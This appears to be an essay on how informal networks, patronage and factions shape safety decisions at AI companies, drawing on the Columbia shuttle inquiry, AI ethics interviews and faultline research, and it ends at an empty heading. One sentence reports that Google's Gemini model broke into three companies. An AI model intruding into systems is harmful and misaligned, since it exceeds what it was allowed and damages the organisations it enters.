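# Informal networks and factions in safety-relevant decisions at AI companies and other organisations

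## Formal rules, informal organisation and four safety decisions

An organisation's formal structure consists of its written posts, the rules for filling them, the reporting lines and the procedures for making decisions. Its informal structure consists of the relationships through which people get work done in practice, including friendships, old loyalties, favours owed and the habit of asking a particular colleague before trying anything risky. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of formal organisation, as administration through written rules and fixed offices. Interest in the informal side grew out of the Hawthorne studies of 1924 to 1932, when researchers at a Western Electric factory near Chicago found workers keeping to output standards that no manager had set.

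The distinction matters for safety at AI companies. A fairly small number of people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide whether to train and release models that the companies think could contribute to severe harm. Anthropic published the first version of its rules for such decisions in September 2023, and the other two companies followed. Personal ties can distort these decisions without anyone breaking a rule, but they can also improve them, because telling a friend in another team is sometimes the quickest way to pass on a warning.

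### Why written rules leave room for discretion

Suppose a firm's travel policy pays for a taxi home when public transport is "not practical". Two employees claim for the same journey at 10:30 pm, when a bus runs every forty minutes. The accounts clerk pays one, a friend who she knows had been at work since seven, and refuses the other, whom she has never met. Both decisions follow the policy. The firm can rewrite it to allow taxis from ten o'clock, which settles the late-bus case, but someone must then decide about an employee with a sprained ankle at nine. Someone has to judge whether each new rule applies, and that person knows some of the people affected better than others.

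Safety rules at AI companies have similar gaps, and the companies have been fairly open about them. Anthropic (2026), in the running history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, lists several ways in which it fell short of the letter of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval had ended, then clarified the ambiguous definition of the interval and lengthened it to six months. Staff also replaced the test tasks named in the policy without amending it, which on one reading they should have done. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case and was probably right, but it had itself interpreted, and then rewritten, a requirement it had missed.

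The capability thresholds in safety frameworks leave a wider gap. A safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model shows them, so its effect depends heavily on how the company decides that a model has shown one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives fairly precise examples of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but it leaves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold to "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

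One such judgement changed in Anthropic's stock-market filings. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that relays Gizmodo, the company warned on 2 November 2026 that it might be nearing the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. In the version of 10 November, it treated that threshold as already reached. Playtech attributed the change to a reassessment, not necessarily to any recent technical discovery. Someone had to make that judgement, but nothing in this second-hand account suggests that friendships or rivalries influenced it.

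### The formal path of a safety decision

The formal process looks much the same at all three companies. A safety team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, compares the results with the company's safety framework and writes up its findings. An internal review body reads the write-up and gives its opinion. The chief executive or another senior figure decides, and the board or one of its committees can review the decision. The companies differ a good deal in how much of this process they spell out.

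OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. The current rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025 with a post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff prepare a report on what the model can do and, for a sufficiently capable model, another on how well the safeguards work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI notes that the group has no power to "filibuster", and leadership can make decisions without it.

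The chief executive picks the advisers, hears them and decides. The board can check this power by reversing leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, also gave the committee itself the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

OpenAI is revising this path. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the highest level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing the next version in August 2026. In a September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues,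 and said it was still working on a framework for that too. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release to outsiders. It added that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every deployment in scope. The weaker wording may be loose drafting in a blog post, or it may mean that somebody now chooses which cases the group sees.

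Anthropic writes Risk Reports that set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a named executive who answers for the policy, give final approval. The company then shares the approved report and the feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to limit the influence of shareholders' interests. This account is a minor outlet's paraphrase and may be out of date, since Anthropic has amended the policy four times since version 3.0, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from July.

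The Trust's role is better documented. Since April 2026 it can request outside review of a Risk Report, it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must approve when Anthropic's case for proceeding rests partly on marginal risk (how little its model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose). Anthropic also has discretion to be more cautious than the policy requires, as version 3.1 makes explicit that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit.

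Google DeepMind publishes the least about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a risk threshold can be released to outside users, or put to high-risk use inside Google, only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company does not name that function, and the framework's section on governance structure is three sentences long. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on the long-term risks of more general AI. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also lists a Responsibility and Safety Council, whose two chairs include the chief operating officer, and an AGI Safety Council led by the co-founder Shane Legg.

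One outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and objected to the reliance on internal judgement. This matters in practice because an employee worried about a launch has to know which of these bodies to approach, and if the written rules leave that open, the employee probably finds out from a colleague.

### Where personal ties can enter

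Four decisions matter most here: whom a company promotes, whom it puts into its safety functions, what it releases, and what its staff report when something goes wrong. Safety functions are the people and teams whose job is to find, measure or limit the harm the company's products may do.

Personal ties can affect promotions because the person making the appointment judges who is ready and who can be trusted. Formal rules usually fix who makes the appointment but leave that judgement open. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for a year, and leadership may reappoint them. A member who wants a second term therefore has a reason to avoid annoying leadership, though this doesn't show that any member has done so. At Anthropic, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer passed in October 2024 from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, as AI Productivity reported. Co-founders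 may go easy on one another, but they may equally speak more bluntly than a hired officer would dare, which is one reason why choosing people for loyalty has benefits as well as drawbacks.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Dario Amodei's account of staff moves at Anthropic. He said the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and in late 2026 was moving more than 100 others. Informal ties can affect these moves when team leaders choose whom to send. A team leader can send her best engineer or the one she can most easily spare, and she will know which of them gets on with the receiving team. Those who move also keep their friends in their old teams, which may help them find out what those teams are doing but may also make them slow to hold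 up a friend's project.

A release decision is the choice to make a model available, to the public or inside the company, and on what conditions. It has the most formal rules of the four decisions, so informal ties mostly influence it before the formal meeting. Someone first decides whether the full review applies. Google DeepMind repeats its critical capability assessment for a later version of a model only if it finds a "substantial modification", and the governance function can waive the assessment for a small release to trusted testers. Someone also decides what evidence the reviewers see. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, can seek an independent expert's opinion or do without one. The group only makes recommendations, so the chief executive can give more weight to informal advice from an old colleague.

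Financial pressure also bears on the decision to pause a release. Anthropic's IPO filing shows who can make that decision, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The question is a fair one for any of the three companies, and no one can answer it in advance from a published procedure.

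An incident report is a notice to a superior or an outside body that something went wrong or nearly did. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern about a possible violation of its framework. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, so they depend less on friends for news. Once a concern about an incident arrives, staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how serious it is, and informal ties can influence both decisions.

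Informal networks can also affect decisions earlier, before any report exists. People who notice something odd tend to ask a colleague whether it is worth mentioning, and the colleague's answer may determine whether they report it. In February 2026 Anthropic in effect made this step part of its rules by giving staff a revised policy on reporting and retaliation, with a route for informal inquiries about possible violations. Unsure employees can now use that route as well as asking a colleague, though whether they do will depend on what their colleagues tell them about it.

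### Network, faction, patronage and norm

"Office politics" covers several things that work differently. An informal network is the pattern of personal ties (advice, friendship, past shared work) through which information and favours pass, regardless of the organisation chart. A faction is a lasting group inside an organisation whose members act together to win posts, resources or decisions for their side. Patronage is the use of discretion over posts, pay or resources to reward personal loyalty. A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation follow because they expect colleagues to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not.

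A hypothetical company, Ardley, sells hospitals an AI model for scheduling operations. A week before anyone files a report, an engineer who shares a car to work with one of the testers tells her that the model has been double-booking operating theatres. She learns this through the informal network. Five of Ardley's managers came from the same start-up. If they only had lunch together, they would be part of the network too, but they are a faction because, year after year, they agree on a position before every launch meeting and support one another for vacancies.

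The head of product now has to choose a test lead, and he passes over the strongest candidate for a man who took his side in a quarrel last year. This is patronage, in which one person gives another a post in return for loyalty. It does not require a group. The new test lead asks the tester to sign off a test that she did not see run, and she refuses. Her contract does not cover the point, but testers consider it wrong to sign off a test they have not seen, and she would be ashamed if testers at other firms heard that she had done so. In this case, a professional norm leads her to resist a superior who can make her life difficult.

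### The evidence and its biases

Most of the measured effects come from spaceflight, medicine, public administration and nuclear power, not the AI industry. Those fields have accident inquiries, personnel records and decades of comparable cases, so researchers can count how often staff kept quiet or who got the job. AI companies are young and keep their personnel files private. A finding from a hospital applies to them only as far as the two settings are alike, and in some respects they are not. Unlike a nurse who hesitates to correct a surgeon, an Anthropic engineer may have shares to protect in a company that investors valued at roughly $1.7 trillion in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

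Outsiders learn about the AI companies themselves from people with something at stake. Company statements give the most detail and are often impossible to check. For example, OpenAI has published figures on its models' progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays TechCrunch, notes that the figures come from internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

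Companies also choose when to make safety announcements. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic announced a six-week delay for safety shortly after its record share sale. It also reports that Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A company's silence is therefore very weak evidence that nothing happened, though none of this makes the companies' statements false.

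Leaks reveal material the company did not choose to publish, but the leaker decides what to include. They also tend to consist of documents, which seldom record who pressured whom. After a draft bill from Anthropic leaked, the critic Nathan Calvin listed conduct by the company that troubled him, and Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, records Amodei's remark that one could suggest ulterior motives for each item on his list. An account of personal ties depends most on knowing people's motives, which a leaked text rarely establishes.

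Lawsuits are better in this respect because they can force people to disclose private messages and testify under oath. The parties still pick the passages that help their case, and a settlement can end disclosure at any time.

Former staff saw these relationships themselves, but many left over a disagreement and some now campaign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the industry's approach to safety. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo joined protesters outside its headquarters to call for a ban on AI systems that build their successors. Such people's accounts of what they saw deserve more weight than their interpretations of former colleagues' motives. Employees who stayed and were content have less reason to speak, and their employer might not want them to.

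OpenAI is the best documented of the companies. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. The dispute and later litigation revealed far more about OpenAI's inner workings than rivals have had to reveal about theirs. OpenAI has also published more about who makes decisions. Critics can object to its line about filibustering because it is public, but they have no comparable detail about Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function". The amount of material on OpenAI is therefore a poor guide to whether personal ties do more damage there than elsewhere.

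## Personal networks and the flow of warnings

A tester who finds a fault in an AI model can raise it through the reporting line or tell someone she knows. Whether the news reaches a person who can delay the launch depends on how many people have to pass it on and whom they trust. Sociologists have studied such routes for decades, and a few of their terms are useful here.

### Ties, closure and brokers

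A tie is a relationship through which two people pass information, advice or favours. Strong ties join people who spend a lot of time together and confide in each other, while weak ties join acquaintances, such as former colleagues who meet twice a year. In 1973 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that weak ties matter more for spreading news than they seem to. A person's close friends usually know each other, so news that travels only between close friends tends to stay within one circle, and most links between separate circles are weak ties.

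Closure is the extent to which a person's contacts also know one another. At Ardley, the hypothetical company from the last section, the testers eat together, and by the end of lunch all of them know about the double-booked operating theatres. Closure is most useful in cases like this, where it spreads a warning through a whole group. The engineers eat elsewhere and find out only through one engineer who shares a car with a tester. If nobody else connects the two groups, she is a broker, a person who links groups that otherwise have no contact and so controls what passes between them. The other engineers don't hear the warning if she is on holiday or decides that the tester is worrying over nothing.

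The kind of tie also matters. The people an employee asks about a technical problem are often not the people she would complain to about her boss. David Krackhardt and Jeffrey Hanson made this point to managers in 1993, when they separated advice networks from trust networks. An awkward warning needs both, because the tester wants a friend who will keep her name out of it, while the chief executive wants to hear from somebody whose technical judgement he respects, and these may be different people who barely know each other.

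### What brokers gained at one company

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), the sociologist Ronald Burt tested whether brokers do better than colleagues who talk mainly within one group. He studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. In an online questionnaire, he asked each of them for one idea to improve the supply chain, who they had discussed it with, who they most often discussed such matters with, and how often those people talked to one another. 455 managers answered the network questions, and Burt matched the results to personnel records on pay, evaluations and promotion. Two senior managers from different business units rated the ideas without seeing who had written them.

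Burt measured closure with a score called network constraint:

$$C_i = \sum_j \Big(p_{ij} + \sum_q p_{iq}\,p_{qj}\Big)^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of manager $i$'s discussion time that goes to contact $j$, and the inner sum adds the time that reaches $j$ indirectly, through every other contact $q$. Suppose a manager divides her time equally among three people. If they never talk to one another, each contributes (1/3)², and her score is 0.33. If all three talk to one another as much as they talk to her, her score rises to about 0.93. Burt multiplied the scores by 100 and adjusted them for very small networks, so a manager with only one discussion partner scores 100.

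Managers with low scores, the brokers, tended to be more successful. In the year after the survey, 42% of all the managers won a promotion or an above-average pay rise. In Burt's model, which adjusted for age, the estimated chance of doing so was 68% for a manager with a score of 10 and 28% for one with a score of 100. Brokers were also more likely to offer an idea, and the judges were less likely to dismiss their ideas.

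This doesn't prove that brokerage causes success, since capable managers may attract contacts in other departments. Burt warned that networks "do not act" and only provide a setting in which people do. According to Chicago Booth's *Neighbor Networks*, his later research also questioned whether brokers benefit just because more information reaches them.

The result is also hard to apply to warnings because senior managers decided which ideas were good, so the study measured suggestions that they liked. They may not welcome a correct warning that would delay a launch by two months. Burt's findings give some reason to expect that brokers will hear about trouble in other teams and speak up about it, but they don't show whether senior managers will listen.

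His map of the company is perhaps more useful here than his results on pay. Among the 89 most senior people he counted 514 discussion ties, only 15 of which linked managers in different business units. When he removed headquarters staff, the average distance between two people rose from 3.2 steps to 5.2. News therefore had to pass between units mostly through headquarters. In the wider network the average distance was 4.2 steps, or about three people in between. Another 193 managers, most of them junior, did not appear on the map because no colleague in the supply chain had named them.

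### How a warning gets lost

Most warnings can be lost when they have to pass through just three people. Suppose that three managers stand between Ardley's tester and its chief executive, and that each forwards a warning with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The warning reaches the chief executive with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. None of the managers has to be dishonest. One may want more evidence first, and another may plan to mention the warning later and forget.

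Now suppose the tester also knows the chief executive's assistant from a choir, and that the assistant gets a message through half the time. The warning fails to reach the chief executive only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.66 × 0.5, or 0.33. The second route therefore nearly doubles the chance that the warning arrives, from 0.34 to 0.67, even though the assistant is fairly unreliable.

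This calculation assumes that the two routes have nothing in common. Suppose the assistant, who is not an engineer, always checks with the head of product before taking a warning to the chief executive, and the head of product is one of the three managers. If he thinks the warning is nonsense, it fails on both routes. If he takes it seriously (probability 0.7), it can still reach the chief executive through the other two managers (0.49) or through the assistant (0.5), and the probability that at least one of these works is 0.745. The overall chance that the warning gets through is 0.7 × 0.745, or about 0.52.

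Even a perfectly reliable assistant could not raise the chance of the warning reaching the chief executive above 0.7, because the head of product can still block it. If the assistant checked with two of the managers, the chance would be 0.42, and if she checked with all three, her involvement would not raise the chance at all. So a tester with several well-placed friends may have fewer routes to the chief executive than she thinks, and she can't easily find out because she doesn't know whom her friends consult.

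The example leaves out distortion. Each person who passes on a warning also shortens it, and the doubts are often what gets cut.

### The Columbia image requests

The best-documented case of a warning passed through several personal contacts comes from NASA's space shuttle Columbia, which took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, Columbia broke up during re-entry, and its seven astronauts died. That August, the independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board published a report that used e-mails, logs and interviews to reconstruct the decisions made during the flight almost hour by hour.

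Engineers who review launch film spotted the strike on the second day. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Under NASA's procedure, a request would normally go from the Mission Evaluation Room, which supplies engineering support during a flight, to the Mission Management Team, and then to the Flight Dynamics Officer, who would ask the military. None of the three requests made during the flight followed this procedure.

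Bob Page, who chaired the film reviewers' group, made the first request for images on 17 January. He contacted Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center who had a Top Secret clearance and knew from an earlier job how to ask for military images. Hale agreed to look into it and acted five days later.

The second came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers from NASA and its contractors who were assessing the possible damage. Some of them took their worries to Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance. On 21 January White rang Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center, and asked what it would take to get pictures. Austin rang a military support office. He stressed that he was only gathering information, but the officer who answered treated the call as a request and started work on it.

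That same afternoon the team formally agreed to seek images and gave the job to Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair. Rocha went through his own engineering department, largely because managers from the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team had taken little part in the team's work. He e-mailed Paul Shack, who managed the department's shuttle office, to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". The board concluded that this route made the request look to shuttle managers like something engineers would like to have, rather than something the flight urgently needed.

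On the morning of 22 January Hale rang a military representative at Kennedy, who was not the person designated for such requests. Within an hour the representative had contacted US Strategic Command, where staff began to identify suitable cameras. Hale also tried to make the request official by asking Phil Engelauf, a senior figure in Mission Operations, to have the Flight Dynamics Officer submit it. Engelauf started to do so.

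Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, what he and Hale had begun. To find out who needed the images, Ham asked Austin, Engelauf and three other managers whether there was a "requirement" for them, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. All except Austin answered that they had not asked for images and knew of no official request. At 8:30 am, within 90 minutes of the request, NASA's liaison officer cancelled it and told the military that NASA could manage with its own resources.

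Ham and her colleagues had other reasons. Turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt its experiments. According to notes the board obtained, Ham also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know what military cameras could do. The board found no sign that anyone had asked.

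The engineers heard about the cancellation and thought it was an answer to Rocha's request, though this was only partly true. A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". Without images, the team could not show that the damage was serious enough to meet that standard. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

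### Whether the informal routes failed

One can argue from this that the informal routes failed, and that Page, White and Rocha should have used the proper procedure. Because Hale and Austin phoned people they knew, the request reached Ham without a named owner or a written justification. Austin's assurance that he was only gathering information made the request easy to withdraw. When Ham tried to find out who had made it, she asked managers who had not, and she got the wrong answer. If the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike, had sent an official request to her committee, she would at least have had to refuse them directly in order to reject it.

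Ham also received reassurance through personal ties. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close connections to shuttle management, told managers that any damage would be a maintenance problem after landing. They regarded him as an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. He knew the tiles but was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, which the foam might have hit. The board found that nobody had properly questioned the limits of his expertise. When he repeated his view at the management meeting of 24 January, some of those listening by telephone could not hear him. Ham replied that he had told her the same thing in her office the other day, so she had heard his view before she heard from the engineers.

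The opposite argument, that only personal routes still carried the engineers' concern to anyone who could act on it, is nearly right. Rocha's e-mail went up a formal reporting line, and the board counted it as a formal request, but the only result was a message the next day that the shuttle's managers were not asking for outside help. The management team was supposed to meet daily but met five times in sixteen days. On 24 January its members heard a short spoken summary of the damage analysis, without the engineers' charts, and asked no technical questions. By then the engineers had dropped a slide saying that they wanted images. Two safety officials, one of them the most senior in NASA, heard about a possible request for images, but neither did anything to obtain them. Only the telephone calls by Hale and Austin got the military to start work.

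The board's one remark about an "informal chain of command" in its account of these days fits this second argument. The day before the cancellation, Engelauf had told a flight director that nobody had directed Mission Operations to ask for photographs. Under the written agreement with the military, the Flight Dynamics Officer was responsible for starting such a request. The board took Engelauf's comment as evidence that people were following an unwritten chain of command instead of the agreement. Informal organisation therefore helped move the request along but probably also helped delay it, because staff were waiting for a signal that the agreement did not mention.

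NASA's excessive formality was also at fault. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised managers and engineers who deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" at the expense of basic safety. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports a similar judgement by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of the board's chapter on history. She saw allegiance to hierarchy and rule-following in the losses of both the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia. After the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer thanked the military for its quick response and asked it to spend nothing on future requests until the proper officer had confirmed them. Under that rule, Hale's call would have achieved nothing.

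The personal routes were weak because, like those of Ardley's assistant, they all led back to the same few managers. On 23 January Rocha found a new contact, Barbara Conte of Mission Operations, who offered to pursue the images through her own department. He declined because he expected that the shuttle's managers would still have to agree. She and a colleague raised his concern with another flight director, Leroy Cain, anyway. Within hours the question was back with people who had already settled it. Cain learned that the shuttle's managers were not interested, spoke to Engelauf, and declared the matter "a dead issue".

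Accounts differ on how much Ham knew. Shortly before the board published its report, Wald and Schwartz (2003) wrote in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that she had no knowledge of the three requests. In the board's account, which is more detailed and deserves more weight, Austin told her about the approaches to the military, though she may not have realised that the Debris Assessment Team was behind them.

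It is also unclear whether pictures would have saved the crew. While the inquiry was still under way, the journalist Tim Furniss reported that nobody knew, although its chairman, Harold Gehman, was unhappy with how NASA had made the decision. But Gehman rejected the idea that nothing could have helped. He told senators that "doing nothing is obviously the wrong answer", according to The Washington Times (2003).

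Columbia is one case, and investigators studied it closely because it ended in disaster. When a phone call between old colleagues prevents an accident, there is no inquiry and nobody records the call. So although Columbia shows how warnings passed through personal contacts can fail, we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

### AI ethics workers and the goodwill of product teams

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on making AI products fairer or safer at technology and consulting firms. The firms ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Most of the interviewees had no power to order a change. They described product teams as friendly and willing in principle, but said these teams often explained that they had a product to launch. One former ethics worker said that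 sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when an ethical problem threatened a launch.

The ethics workers therefore relied on people they knew. One of them, called Dave in the study, found out who had the most influence in a product team and made sure those people were in the room when he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, worried about how often she could message an engineer before becoming a nuisance.

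These methods sometimes worked, but the ethics workers spent their time with the teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not. As a result, a product's chance of a proper check depended partly on how its team felt about being checked. The teams least willing to talk were presumably often the ones that most needed the attention, though Ali and colleagues did not measure this.

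Reorganisations made personal ties harder to maintain. Managers moved people between teams so often that one intern had three bosses in three months, and a single reshuffle could break ties that had taken a long time to build. Some groups had no ties in the first place. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a team at their company that worked on responsible AI.

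Speaking up could also be risky. Dave left one company partly because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, without any protection.

The sample is small and probably not typical. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or their employers' legal advice, so workers at the most secretive companies may be missing. The interviewees were mostly concerned with fairness and similar harms in ordinary products, and few, if any, were testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

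The study is also dated, since it came out in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework. A few of the interviewees already worked under similar rules, which required an assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses, and most of them liked the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have rules of this kind, so their testers no longer need a product manager's goodwill to schedule a dangerous-capability test, at least for models that their company's framework covers.

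They may still depend on it to learn what the test should look for. The engineers who trained a model know where it behaved oddly, and a compulsory test will not necessarily reveal this. The technical staff whom Anthropic moved into safety work in 2026 could act as brokers for a while. But their ties to their old teams will fade as colleagues move on, and after a couple of years or another reorganisation, somebody will have to get to know the new staff.

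## Factions inside a company

Members of a faction keep acting together to win posts, resources or decisions, whereas testers who swap news over lunch may not want anything as a group. A group that breaks up after one vote is not a faction, and neither are people who want the same thing but never coordinate.

### Departments, cliques, coalitions and disagreements

Departments are groups that the employer creates. At Ardley, a hypothetical company that makes scheduling software for hospitals, the sales staff want early launches because they earn commission. Arguing for an early launch is their job, and everyone at a launch meeting expects them to do it. They start to behave as a faction if they also campaign, year after year, to put a friendly salesman in charge of testing.

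A clique is a closed circle of friends. Its members may be unpleasant to outsiders, but they have no joint aims at work. A temporary coalition forms around a joint aim and then dissolves. For example, Ardley's sales staff and engineers might unite to stop the company moving its office to another town, then go back to ignoring each other. However, Pearce, Stevenson and Porter complained in *Coalitions in the organizational context* that researchers used the word "coalition" inconsistently, although the concept had been prominent in their field for more than 25 years.

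Honest professional disagreement is the hardest of these to tell from a faction, because most factions contain people who sincerely believe what they say. Suppose two of Ardley's testers think that one double-booked operating theatre in 500 is too many, and a third thinks hospitals can accept that rate. They can argue for months without forming a faction. It helps to ask whether new evidence would change anyone's mind, and whether the same people also take the same side on unrelated matters, such as who gets a vacant post. An outsider can answer the second question more easily, because appointments leave a record.

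### March's firm without a single goal

Some conflict between groups is normal, and the American organisation theorist James March built a theory of the firm on it. In "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962) and a 1963 book with Richard Cyert, he argued that only people have goals, and that a firm's policy results from bargaining among its managers, workers, investors and others. He rejected the economists' picture of a firm that pursues one goal, profit. In his account, the executive is a political broker who can't settle every conflict with money, because many participants want a say in policy.

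The resulting bargains may conflict with each other. Cyert and March described firms that live with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time and by letting each department solve its own problems. Spare resources, which they called slack, make this easier. A company with plenty of money and staff can give several groups what they want, but when these run short it can't keep all its promises.

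OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, listed the company's failure to provide it among its scandals of spring 2024. One ordinary explanation, based on March's theory, is that other teams wanted the same chips and had a stronger bargaining position, though that doesn't excuse the broken promise.

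### Faultlines and their measured effects

March explains why groups bargain, but not where a company is likely to split. In 1998 Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan proposed the concept of faultlines, hypothetical lines that may divide a group into subgroups. They argued that differences between members matter most when they coincide. A team of three engineers and three lawyers, half of them in their twenties and half in their fifties, has a strong faultline if all the engineers are young and all the lawyers are old. The faultline is weaker if each profession includes both young and old members, although the team is just as diverse.

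Researchers call a faultline dormant when it exists only in the make-up of a team, and activated once the members see themselves as split.

*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011), an early meta-analysis, has been retracted, so its effect sizes are unsafe to use. It combined 39 studies of 4,366 teams and concluded that strong faultlines increased conflict and reduced performance. Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing* reported that the two researchers retracted the paper themselves after finding errors that they believed might affect the conclusions.

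Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues later pooled more data, from 168 studies of 24,953 teams, in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (2024). Teams with strong dormant faultlines had more conflict, but the researchers found no direct link with performance. The harm depended on whether the faultlines were activated. After the researchers controlled for activation, dormant faultlines were associated with better exchange and use of information, presumably because people with different backgrounds know different things.

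Zhang and Chen (2023), in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance*, give usable effect sizes from 96 studies. They separated surface-level faultlines, which follow visible traits such as age, sex, education and length of service, from deep-level ones, which follow values, attitudes and ways of making decisions. They then estimated each step from a faultline to a team's results as a correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

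| Step | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Surface-level faultline and the formation of subgroups | 0.13 |
| Deep-level faultline and the formation of subgroups | 0.49 |
| Subgroups and the quality of cooperation | −0.32 |
| Quality of cooperation and team performance | 0.33 |

Multiplying the effects along the chain gives a rough estimate of the total effect on performance. For deep-level faultlines, 0.49 × −0.32 × 0.33 is about −0.05, and for surface-level faultlines the product is about −0.01. Zhang and Chen's full model gave −0.049 and −0.015. Both effects are small, even though teams that have split into subgroups tend to cooperate noticeably worse.

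The effects of faultlines also vary with the age of the team. Surface-level faultlines had a correlation of 0.25 with the formation of subgroups in teams that had existed for less than a year. In older teams the correlation was 0.08, which Zhang and Chen could not distinguish from zero. By contrast, deep-level faultlines had a less favourable relationship with performance in older teams, where the correlation was −0.13, than in short-lived ones, where it was 0.08. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

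Beliefs about how dangerous AI is are a deep-level difference, so they might divide an AI company more as colleagues get to know each other. The figure of 0.49 is uncertain evidence for this, because it comes from only three estimates and the plausible range runs from 0.15 to 0.83. Thatcher and colleagues found, by contrast, that members were more likely to perceive a split when the faultline followed demographic traits. Most of the studies also concern small teams, and an AI company with thousands of employees may behave differently from a team of eight. *Organizational Demographic Faultlines* (2021) is one of the rarer attempts to apply the idea to whole organisations.

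### The "musketeers" at Furness General Hospital

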